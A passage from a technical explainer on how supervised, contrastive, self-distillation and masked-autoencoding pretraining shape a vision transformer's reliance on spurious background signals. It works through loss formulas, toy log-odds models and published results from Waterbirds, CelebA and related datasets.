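# Supervised versus self-supervised pretraining and a vision transformer's reliance on spurious signals

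## Vision transformers, pretraining objectives and spurious signals

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and mixes information among the vectors before a final layer classifies the image. Researchers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns general visual features from a large collection of images. It then learns from labelled images to use those features for a particular classification task. Pretraining is supervised if it uses labels, and self-supervised if it uses a task built from the images alone, such as filling in missing parts. The pretraining objective is the quantity that pretraining optimises.

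*$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) opens with a photograph of a man holding a cow by a rein. A linear classifier on vision-transformer features labels the photograph "horse". Men with reins mostly appear in photographs of horses. A classifier that Rammohan and colleagues train on crops around the animal correctly labels it "cow".

The man and the rein are a spurious signal, an image feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label names. The animal's body is a core feature, one that belongs to the labelled object. Many papers use the term "shortcut" instead of "spurious signal". In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features a model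 picks up easily.

Backgrounds are the most common spurious signal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial tagging service a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. A photograph of cows on a beach got five tags about water, shore and the absence of people, but none for an animal. The researchers then trained a convolutional network, the older type of vision model, on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from the same cameras and 41% of pictures from cameras in other places. Lighting also differs between places, so the background may not account for the whole increase. When they cropped every picture to the animal, the error rate still rose from 8% for the same cameras to nearly 20% for the others.

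A feature is spurious only relative to a label. If the task were to find people holding reins, the man would be the core feature and the cow would be spurious. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, so nothing in the image is spurious at that stage.

### Reliance and encoding

Reliance is how much a model's prediction changes when a feature is removed, corrupted or made to conflict with the label. If someone paints over the man and the rein in the cow photograph and the score for "horse" collapses, the classifier was relying on them. Reliance differs from encoding, which is the presence of a feature in the model's internal representation, whether or not a prediction uses it. An experimenter can test for encoding by training a small extra classifier to detect a rein from the internal vectors.

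A toy version makes the difference plain. Let the internal representation hold just two numbers, $a$ for the animal's shape and $r$ for the rein, and let the score for "horse" be

$$s = w_a a + w_r r,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_r$ are the weights that the final layer gives to each. The model encodes the rein if $r$ varies with the presence of a rein. It relies on the rein to the extent that $w_r r$ moves the score, and if $w_r$ is zero it encodes the rein without relying on it at all.

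Real networks can learn to recognise an object and still rely too heavily on its background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds in the training set are on the matching background. Models are usually scored by worst-group accuracy, which is their accuracy on the combination of bird and background they handle worst, typically one that breaks the pattern, such as waterbirds on land. A network trained on these images reached 73.8%, but it reached 93.7% on the same kind of bird against plain grey. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the correlation perfect in training, so that no waterbird appeared on land, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, while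 the score against grey stayed at 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained without misleading backgrounds.

A harsher test used images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and only the bottom half determined the label. When the two halves were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy was 0%. In two of the three datasets of this type, a logistic regression fitted to the same network's features, on data without the correlation, could still predict the label from the bottom half with high accuracy. The experiments show that a network can encode a feature without relying on it, but they used convolutional networks, so the extent to which this happens in vision transformers remains open.

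*Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on language models, cites earlier findings that a probe can recover a property from a model with high accuracy even when the model does not need that property for its task. A successful probe for backgrounds would therefore be poor evidence that a classifier uses them.

Some reliance on a spurious signal can be correct, because a statistically optimal classifier gives the signal some weight when it is correlated with the core feature. Hermann and colleagues know the optimal classifier for their synthetic data, so they subtract its reliance on the signal from the model's and call the difference shortcut bias. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for photographs of cows, so researchers can measure a model's reliance on the signal there but not how much of that reliance is excessive.

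### How ViT-B/16 turns an image into a class

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their ViT-B/16 ("B" for base size, 16 for the side of a patch in pixels) is now a standard model for comparing training methods.

The network divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The same learned matrix maps every patch to a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and the network adds a position vector to each token to record the patch's place in the grid. It also puts a CLS (for "class") token in front, which makes the sequence 197 tokens long. The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so any information it holds at the end about a particular image has come from the patches.

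Twelve layers follow, and each begins with attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Learned matrices derive three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores each token's query against every token's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each token then receives the average of all the values, weighted by its own row. Every layer of ViT-B/16 does this in twelve parallel "heads" with $d = 64$, so that different heads can mix the tokens in different ways. The layer adds the result to its input tokens and passes each token separately through a small two-layer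 network.

After the last layer, a linear map converts the final CLS vector into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network has 86 million parameters. A smaller version, ViT-S/16, also has twelve layers but half the vector length and half the heads.

A convolutional network first combines neighbouring pixels, then gradually combines information from farther apart in the image. In a ViT, a patch showing a horse's rein or a watermark in the corner can feed the CLS token directly in the first layer. The architecture doesn't distinguish patches of the object from patches of its surroundings, so only training determines how much each contributes.

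### Four training losses

**Labels.** The supervised route attaches the class scores during pretraining and minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} y_k \log p_k .$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is the target, which in the plain version is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The loss is small when the true class gets a probability near one. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the best-known model of this type, DeiT, on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but is trained differently, with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Touvron and colleagues also softened the target, giving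 0.9 to the true class and splitting the remaining 0.1 among the other 999 classes. The error signal enters only through the CLS token, and the class label is the only information about a photograph's content that the training supplies.

**DINO.** Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, replaced the label with the output of a second network. Two networks of identical architecture, the student and the teacher, receive different crops of one image, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. Each network ends in a vector of $K$ numbers, and none of the $K$ positions has an assigned meaning. A softmax turns them into distributions:

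$$P_s(x') = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x')}{\tau_s}\right), \qquad P_t(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x) - c}{\tau_t}\right).$$

In these formulas $x$ and $x'$ are crops, $g_s$ and $g_t$ are the raw outputs of student and teacher, $\tau_s$ and $\tau_t$ are "temperatures" that set how peaked the distributions are, and $c$ is a centre, explained below. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{x \in G} \; \sum_{x' \in V \setminus \{x\}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} P_t(x)^{(i)} \log P_s(x')^{(i)} .$$

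$V$ is the set of all crops from one image, and $V \setminus \{x\}$ is that set without the crop $x$. $G$ is the set of two "global" crops, which are 224 by 224 pixels and cover most of the image. The other crops are "local", measuring 96 by 96 pixels and covering a small part of it. The index $i$ runs over the $K$ outputs. The student processes every crop and the teacher processes only the global ones, so the student has to match the teacher's output for most of the image even when its own input is a local crop.

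No gradient reaches the teacher. After each step its parameters $\theta_t$ move slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta_s$,

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda \theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s ,$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training, which makes the teacher a slow moving average of past students. The arrangement has an obvious way to fail. If both networks gave the same output for every image, they would agree perfectly and would have learned nothing. Two devices prevent this collapse. Centring subtracts $c$, a running average of the teacher's outputs, so that no single position can dominate; on its own it would drive the outputs towards a uniform distribution. A low teacher temperature (0.04 at first, then 0.07, against 0.1 for the student) sharpens the distribution and pulls the other way.

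**Contrastive learning.** Here the network has to recognise two altered views of one image as belonging together, among views of other images. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, built MoCo-v3, the main vision-transformer example, on a loss named InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_0/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\tau}} .$$

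The vector $q$ is the network's output for one random crop of an image. $k_0$ is the output for another crop of the same image from a second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first's, like those of DINO's teacher. $k_1$ to $k_N$ are the second encoder's outputs for the $N$ other images in the batch, called "negatives". The dot products measure similarity between vectors scaled to length one, and the temperature $\tau$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.2, controls how strongly the closest negatives count. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss, points out that it is again a cross-entropy, where the correct "class" is the matching view, one of 4,096 candidates with the default batch of 4,096 images.

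DINO's loss compares only crops of the same image and uses no negatives, and *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, classes it as self-distillation rather than contrastive learning. DINO is also often listed as contrastive. *Teaching Matters*, by Walmer, Suri and colleagues, groups it with MoCo-v3, which also uses crops and a second network whose weights are a moving average of the first's.

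**Masked autoencoding.** He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide a random 75% of the patches, 147 of the 196, and train the model to paint them back in. The vision transformer (the encoder) processes only the 49 visible patches. A small second transformer, the decoder, takes the resulting tokens together with placeholders for the gaps and outputs pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches,

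$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $|M|$ is their number, $x_i$ is the vector of 768 true pixel values in patch $i$, and $\hat{x}_i$ is the decoder's reconstruction. After pretraining, He and colleagues throw the decoder away and keep the encoder. The high share of hidden patches has a purpose. Neighbouring patches resemble one another so closely that a model could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures, without any grasp of what the picture contains.

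In MAE, the error signal comes through the patches, and the loss uses no second view, no other image and no summary of the whole image. The other three losses act on the CLS token, which Walmer and colleagues call "only a placeholder" in MAE. These self-supervised objectives have little in common beyond the absence of labels, so a result for DINO can't be assumed to hold for MAE.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs. CLIP is therefore supervised by language rather than by class labels.

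### The readout

A model pretrained with DINO, MoCo-v3 or MAE outputs vectors without class labels. Turning it into a classifier requires a further step that uses labels, called the readout. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as pretraining an encoder without labels, then either fine-tuning it or fitting a light prediction head with whatever labels are available.

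Readouts differ in how much training they involve. Nearest-neighbour classification involves none. It stores the features of the labelled training images and gives a new image the label that wins a weighted vote among the training images with the closest features. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs. The linear probe, the lightest common readout that involves training, freezes the pretrained network and trains a single linear layer to predict the classes from its features. Partial fine-tuning updates the last few layers and freezes the rest. Full fine-tuning attaches a new linear layer and continues training the whole network on labels, so the features change.

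In the toy model of the rein, pretraining determines $a$ and $r$, a linear probe determines the weights $w_a$ and $w_r$, and fine-tuning can change all four. A self-supervised network therefore has no reliance, in the sense defined above, until a readout is trained on labels. Before then it encodes features but makes no class prediction that disturbing the rein could change. If the labelled data pair horses with reins, the readout can also learn the spurious signal. A supervised model already has a class layer from pretraining, but the usual practice for a new task is to replace that layer, so it too needs a new readout.

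The choice of readout can reverse the ranking of two pretraining methods on ImageNet accuracy. With ViT-L and a linear probe, MoCo-v3 reaches 77.6% and MAE 73.5%, but with full fine-tuning MoCo-v3 reaches 84.1% and MAE 84.9%. Updating a single layer of the MAE model is enough to raise its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. He and colleagues conclude that linear probing and fine-tuning results are "largely uncorrelated", and that MAE's features are strong but hard for a linear layer to use. These figures measure accuracy, not reliance on spurious signals, but they show that results depend on the readout as well as the pretrained model. Every comparison of pretraining objectives compares combinations of pretraining and readout, and changing the readout alone can change how much a classifier relies on backgrounds.

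### The question in exact form

Supervised and self-supervised pretraining can be compared by pretraining two copies of one architecture on the same images, one with labels and the other with DINO, MoCo-v3 or MAE, and then giving both the same readout on the same labelled data. The question is whether the finished classifiers differ in how much they rely on spurious signals, and which relies on them more. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared supervised, DINO and MAE versions of ViT-B/16 in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* and concluded that the training method has a substantial effect.

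Published models seldom meet all of these conditions. Walmer and colleagues study a supervised ViT-B/16 that was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images, before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. A difference between it and a DINO model trained only on ImageNet-1K could therefore come from the images as easily as from the labels. Rammohan and colleagues choose a closer pair, DeiT-S/16 and DINO's ViT-S/16, both trained on ImageNet-1K, and call them "identical except for the objective". This is accurate for the architecture and images, but less clearly so for the rest of the training recipe, such as augmentation, length and regularisation. DINO's recipe adds small local crops, blur and solarisation (the inversion of bright pixels), while DeiT's adds softened labels and several altered copies of the same image within a batch. The local crops are especially hard to classify as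 recipe or objective, because they are a form of augmentation but also part of how DINO's loss is defined.

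## Which features each training objective rewards

For example, a network might be trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with equally many of each in the training set. The background (water or land) matches the label in 95% of the photographs. The core cue, the shape of the bill and feet, indicates the right label in only 90%, because blur or reeds sometimes obscure the bird. The two cues fail independently, so a waterbird on land is no more likely to have an obscured bill than a waterbird on water. Training on labels, on pairs of views and on hidden patches rewards these cues differently.

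### Labels

When cues are independent given the label, the best classifier adds up their log-odds. The background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 towards the class it suggests, and the core cue contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20. The best score for "waterbird" is therefore

$$s = 2.94\,b + 2.20\,c,$$

where $b$ is +1 for water and −1 for land, and $c$ is +1 for a bill that looks like a waterbird's and −1 otherwise. If the cues agree, the classifier is 99.4% sure. For a clearly visible waterbird on land the score is −0.75, and the classifier answers "landbird" with a probability of 68%. Whenever the cues disagree, it follows the background.

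| Cues the classifier uses | Accuracy on all birds | Accuracy on birds against the wrong background | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 0% | 0.199 |
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| Both, weighted optimally | 95% | 0% | 0.119 |

Using the bird as well as the background lowers the loss from 0.199 to 0.119, so supervised training does reward learning the bird. In this example, the bird changes the classifier's confidence but not its decisions. Once the network can identify the bird correctly more than 95% of the time, every decision follows the bird instead. At 97%, the bird's log-odds weight is 3.48. Real cues also vary in strength, and a very clear bird can outweigh a background, which is presumably why the Waterbirds network of Kirichenko and colleagues still classified most of its worst group correctly.

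### Simplicity bias

The calculation assumes that training finds the best classifier, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions over complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. Water is a colour and texture spread over most of the picture, while a bill is a small shape whose position and pose vary. Simplicity bias therefore probably makes the network rely on water even more than the log-odds imply.

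A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how this can happen even when the core cue is never wrong. The input has two numbers, $\beta_c y$ for the core cue and $\beta_s a$ for the spurious one. The label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability $\alpha$, while $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set how strongly each cue shows in the input. A linear model learns the spurious cue in preference to the core cue when

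$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c .$$

The two sides are proportional to the first steps that gradient descent takes on the two weights when both start at zero. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the factor in brackets is 0.9, so a background only 12% stronger than the bird gets the larger weight at first, although the bird predicts the label more reliably.

The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: the learner picks the rule $p$ with the smallest total

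$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training images and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. Suppose the bird were right 99% of the time. A bird rule would then save about 0.21 bits per label compared with a background rule. If it took 10,000 more bits to describe, it would become the cheaper rule after about 49,000 images. In the original example, where the bird is right only 90% of the time, the background rule is both simpler and more accurate, and more data can bring only the combined rule, which still follows the background.

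Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark, and the networks switched between cues in the order it predicted. The theory also implies that extra data can do harm, because a watermark too complicated to be worth memorising in a small dataset can become worth memorising when there are enough images.

Simplicity bias depends on the model's design and the optimiser as well as the supervised loss. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that transformers have this bias too, and traces much of it to design choices such as the activation function. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared optimisers on images of digits that contained a spurious pixel. Ordinary gradient descent did better than the newer optimiser Muon when the pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright, because gradient descent concentrates on the dominant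 feature while Muon learns both features at once.

### Two views of one image

The losses of MoCo-v3 and DINO reward features that appear in both views of an image and differ between images. The 95% agreement between background and label does not enter these losses directly.

MoCo-v3 has to pick the matching view out of 4,096 candidates, which takes 12 bits of information. Knowing that the picture shows water rules out about half the candidates and is worth one bit, provided both views always reveal the background. If the two views agree on it only 95% of the time, the cue is worth

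$$1 + 0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}.$$

The background would be worth the same number of bits if water had nothing to do with waterbirds. The bird's value is calculated the same way. If small crops often cut off the bill, so that two views agree on the type of bird only 80% of the time, the bird is worth 0.28 bits, well under half as much as the background.

The correlation still matters indirectly, because it makes the bird partly redundant with the background. If the network has encoded the background perfectly, the distinction between waterbird and landbird can add at most 0.29 bits, since the background already predicts it 95% of the time. Finer details of the bird, such as its pose or markings, can add more because the background doesn't predict them.

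DINO has no list of candidates, but centring and sharpening have a comparable effect because they force the output to vary between images and to be confident about each one. DINO also trains the student on local crops, and many of these contain hardly any of a bird that fills 30 of the 196 patches, or about 15% of the picture. A student that receives a crop of plain water must still match the teacher's output for the whole scene. This is easy if that output depends on the water. If it depends on the bird, the student can predict the bird from the water and be right 95% of the time, so a correlation between object and background can enter the features without any labels. This argument is based on the form of the loss, and most published experiments on the question use other methods.

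The augmentations determine which features both views share. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, point out that two random crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour without recognising anything. Randomly changing the colours of each view removes most of the reward for doing this. In the example, if colour changes reduced the agreement between views from 95% to 60%, the value of a colour cue would fall from 0.71 bits to 0.03. They would also reduce the value of a bird's plumage, which is a core feature. Augmentation devalues the properties it disturbs, including the traces a camera leaves, whether or not they belong to the object.

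### Feature suppression

An easy feature can stop a network from learning a harder one, which is usually called feature suppression. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define it strictly, saying that a network suppresses a feature if the network's outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) defines it relative to a target task, so only losing features from a chosen set counts as suppression.

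Chen, Luo and Li added competing features to images and trained convolutional networks on them with SimCLR, a contrastive method related to MoCo-v3. In one experiment, they put two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. When both digits were the same size, a linear probe classified the fixed-size digit with 98.7% accuracy. When the other digit was 60 by 60, that accuracy fell to 24.9%, compared with 16.6% for an untrained network. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 delayed the drop but did not prevent it. Networks trained with labels stayed at about 99% throughout.

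In a second experiment, the researchers attached a random number to each image as extra channels, identical in both views. A few bits were enough to ruin the features that SimCLR learned from the picture. Twelve perfectly shared bits are nearly enough to identify one image among 4,096, so the picture adds little further information. Preliminary tests showed the same problem with BYOL, which like DINO has a student and a teacher but no negatives. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was barely affected.

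A third dataset had digits overlaid on ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digits grew, SimCLR's features became better for classifying digits and much worse for classifying ImageNet images, while a supervised network's accuracy barely changed. The digits had no connection with the ImageNet labels, so the supervised loss didn't reward using them, and the result doesn't show that supervised training resists spurious signals. The supervised loss does reward using a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time, as the log-odds show.

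Feature suppression can occur even when optimisation succeeds. Robinson and colleagues proved that, for any given feature, a network that discards it and another that separates its values can both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, under the simplifying assumptions of evenly distributed features and unlimited negatives. *Predictive Closure* (2026) makes the related point that the loss in JEPA, a method that predicts one observation's features from another's, doesn't explicitly specify which features to keep.

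Robinson and colleagues trained 33 convolutional networks on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with lower contrastive loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the task harder, with a lower temperature or with negatives more similar to the image, improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour. If every candidate shows water, for example, the network cannot use water to find the match and has to use the birds. To avoid losing colour recognition, the researchers devised another method, which alters the encoded vectors to remove whatever features the network is currently using to find the match. It reduced suppression without the trade-off.

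Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, asked which of many equally good solutions training is likely to find. They analysed a linear model and assumed that training favours the solution with the smallest weights, a form of simplicity bias. That solution loses the class feature completely if the output vector has too few dimensions, because it then keeps only the features that vary most across images. It also loses the class feature completely if augmentation disturbs that feature but leaves a rich variety of backgrounds intact, and in this case a longer output vector doesn't help. In tests on convolutional networks with random bits attached to CIFAR-10 images, increasing the network's width from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the ten classes from 34.4% to 76.7%.

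Supervised training can discard information as well. Xue and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with a contrastive loss that pulls together all images with the same label, using only the 20 broad categories as labels. The network first learned to separate the 100 finer classes, then partly unlearned the distinction. Combining this loss with the ordinary contrastive loss raised accuracy on the finer classes from 26.1% to 41.4%. Labels therefore narrow what a network encodes to the features that help predict them, including the background if it helps.

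*CytoNet* (2025) gives an example from real microscope images of brain tissue. SimCLR's features grouped patches by blood vessels and general tissue structure, and often not by brain area. This finding comes from inspecting four reference patches and their nearest neighbours, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Augmentations that erase the object first

Contrastive learning only pulls together views of the same image, yet different images can end up close together. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes this to crops that look alike. If photographs of two different cars yield nearly the same crop, training draws the photographs together too. This is useful when the crop shows part of a car, but similar crops of open water would also connect a duck with a sparrow photographed at the seaside.

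Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, measured whether augmentation makes it harder to tell apart groups that differ in class or groups that differ in a spurious feature. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP features to separate pairs of groups, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on water, and then tested them on augmented images. A high error means that augmentation makes the two groups hard to distinguish. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups that share a background but differ in class, and 11.2% for groups that share a class but differ in background, so augmentation obscured the bird more than the background. The error was also higher for groups that differ in class on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour is the label and gender the spurious signal (10.4% against 3.7%), and on two other datasets.

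A toy model shows the consequence. Let $\rho$ be the chance of a training pair whose two views agree in both class and background, $s$ the chance of one that agrees only in background, $i$ only in class, and $o$ in neither. With four groups of equal size, a simplified contrastive loss places every image at

$$\pm\sqrt{\rho + s - i - o} \;\text{ on a background axis and }\; \pm\sqrt{\rho + i - s - o} \;\text{ on a class axis.}$$

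If $s$ is larger than $i$, as in the measurements, images that differ in background lie farther apart than images that differ in class. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier will then follow the background. In the toy model, this also requires class and background to be correlated in the labelled data. If the labelled data are balanced, a classifier can still separate the classes along the class axis.

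In trained networks, fitting linear probes on balanced data did not bring self-supervised features up to the worst-group accuracy of supervised ones. The researchers pretrained ResNets, which are convolutional, from random weights with SimSiam, another method that matches two views without negatives. On Spurious CIFAR-10, where coloured lines correlate with the class, SimSiam features reached a worst-group accuracy of 43.4%, against 79.6% for supervised features. On CelebA the figures were 77.5% and 81.7%. The supervised features also had higher average accuracy, by 15 points on Spurious CIFAR-10 and 10 on CelebA, so part of each gap reflects weaker SimSiam features in general. On CelebA, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was smaller for SimSiam than for the supervised model.

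Balancing the groups during pretraining, a standard remedy in supervised learning, did not help consistently. Repeating images from rare groups raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on Spurious CIFAR-10. This fits the theory, because the connections come from the augmentations and remain when the groups are equal in size.

Their remedy, LateTVG, changes the network rather than the images. One view of an image passes through the ordinary encoder and the other through a copy with the smallest weights in its last few layers set to zero. Training pulls the two outputs together. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that pruning removes what the copy has learned about rare examples, which raises the loss on them and so gives them more influence on training. LateTVG uses no labels or group information in pretraining, and it raised SimSiam's worst-group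 accuracy from 77.5% to 83.1% on CelebA and from 43.4% to 61.4% on Spurious CIFAR-10.

It is less clear that LateTVG reduces reliance on backgrounds in photographs. On Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious cues, the researchers greyed out the object and took LateTVG's lower accuracy on these images as a sign that it relied less on the surroundings. But its accuracy on intact images was also lower. Greying out the object reduced accuracy by about the same amount for both methods, 17.9 points for the ordinary SimSiam model and between 17.6 and 18.5 for the LateTVG models.

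### Reconstruction

In MAE, a region's contribution to the loss depends on its area. If a bird fills 30 of an image's 196 patches and the mask is random, the background makes up about 85% of the hidden patches. It also accounts for about 85% of the reconstruction loss if every patch has equal error. Smooth water is easier to reconstruct than feathers, so its share of the loss may shrink during training. Even so, MAE cannot reconstruct images well without encoding the background.

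In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue that reconstruction favors the wrong features for classification. They split TinyImageNet images into the directions along which pixels vary most and least. A convolutional network trained on the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on the bottom directions, which held 20% of the variance, reached 55%. Autoencoders learned the top directions first and the bottom ones far more slowly, and the researchers suggest this explains MAE's long training. In their linear analysis, reconstruction and classification required similar features when images had no background, and much less similar features when they did.

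Low reconstruction error is also a poor indicator of whether a model has learned useful features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of convolutional autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with and without an extra classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The review *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) explains that, in general, a representation learned by reconstruction ignores features that have little effect on the error.

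Masking changes part of this. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, compare linear autoencoders with and without masks. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $r$ is the direction that the model encodes, the rewards are

$$r^{\top}\Sigma\, r \;\text{ without masks, and }\; \rho(1-\rho)\, r^{\top}(\Sigma - \text{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r \;\text{ with masks,}$$

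where $\rho$ is now the share of hidden inputs. Subtracting the diagonal removes every input's own variance and leaves only its correlation with other inputs. The grain of a camera sensor that varies independently from pixel to pixel therefore earns nothing, since nobody can predict a hidden pixel's grain from its neighbours. The researchers proved that the masked model can find a shared signal under noise that defeats the unmasked one however much data it has per input dimension. Their noise is independent in every coordinate, though, and a lake is not. Visible water predicts hidden water very well, so masking removes the reward for noise but keeps the reward for backgrounds. They also trained a ViT-Base, but to test the benefit of drawing fresh masks, not the effect of backgrounds.

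Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, put supervised learning, reconstruction and joint embedding into one linear theory. Joint embedding means matching the features of two views, as DINO and MoCo-v3 do. The data contain useful features and irrelevant ones, and the augmentation adds random variation that imitates the irrelevant features with strength $\alpha$. Supervised learning can discard the irrelevant features with enough data, whatever the augmentation. The self-supervised methods cannot, even with unlimited data, unless $\alpha^2$ exceeds a threshold. For a single irrelevant feature with variance $\lambda$ the thresholds are

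$$\alpha^2_{\text{reconstruction}} = \frac{\lambda}{\eta^2} - \frac{\theta}{\lambda} - 1, \qquad \alpha^2_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{\theta}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the variance that the rest of the augmentation adds along the irrelevant feature, while $\eta$ and $\delta$ depend on the useful features and the augmentation along them. The important difference is the term $\lambda/\eta^2$, which grows without limit as the irrelevant feature gets stronger. If the useful feature and the rest of the augmentation both have variance 1, then $\eta^2$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5. An irrelevant feature with variance 4 then requires an $\alpha^2$ of 6.75 for reconstruction and 0.75 for joint embedding. At a variance of 100, the requirements are about 199 and 0.99. When irrelevant features are weak, reconstruction requires a smaller $\alpha^2$ than joint embedding.

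The researchers tested the prediction on vision transformers with linear probes on ImageNet-100. As pixelation, noise and zoom blur went from mild to severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE and 10.5% for DINO, relative to the mild level. These corruptions affect both the object and the background, so the result supports the theory's account of strong noise more than any claim about backgrounds.

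The irrelevant features in the theory are also independent of the label, unlike a spurious signal, and the favourable result for supervised learning depends on this independence. With more photographs, a supervised network can learn to ignore sensor noise because the noise doesn't predict the label. But if 95% of waterbirds are on water, the background does predict the label, and adding more such photographs won't change that.

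### From encoding to reliance

None of these rewards determines how much the model relies on each cue, because the readout still has to combine them. If pretraining has left both cues fully readable, a linear probe trained on the original bird data learns the same weights as before, 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the bird, whether the features came from labels, DINO or MAE. The objective matters when it changes how accurately the readout can recover each cue. Suppose a probe on MAE features could identify the bird correctly only 80% of the time. The bird's weight would then be ln 4 = 1.39, and the background would dominate even more. If fine-tuning raised that accuracy to 97%, the bird's weight would be 3.48, and the same pretrained model would rely more on the bird than on the background. Better encoding of the bird can therefore reduce reliance on the background even if the background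 remains fully encoded.

Encoding the background less accurately has a similar effect. If, after augmentation, the network recognised water or land correctly only 80% of the time, the background it recognised would match the label in 77% of photographs (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). The log-odds of a match would fall from 2.94 to 1.21, and a bird cue that is right 90% of the time would outweigh the background.

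## Removing image patches one at a time

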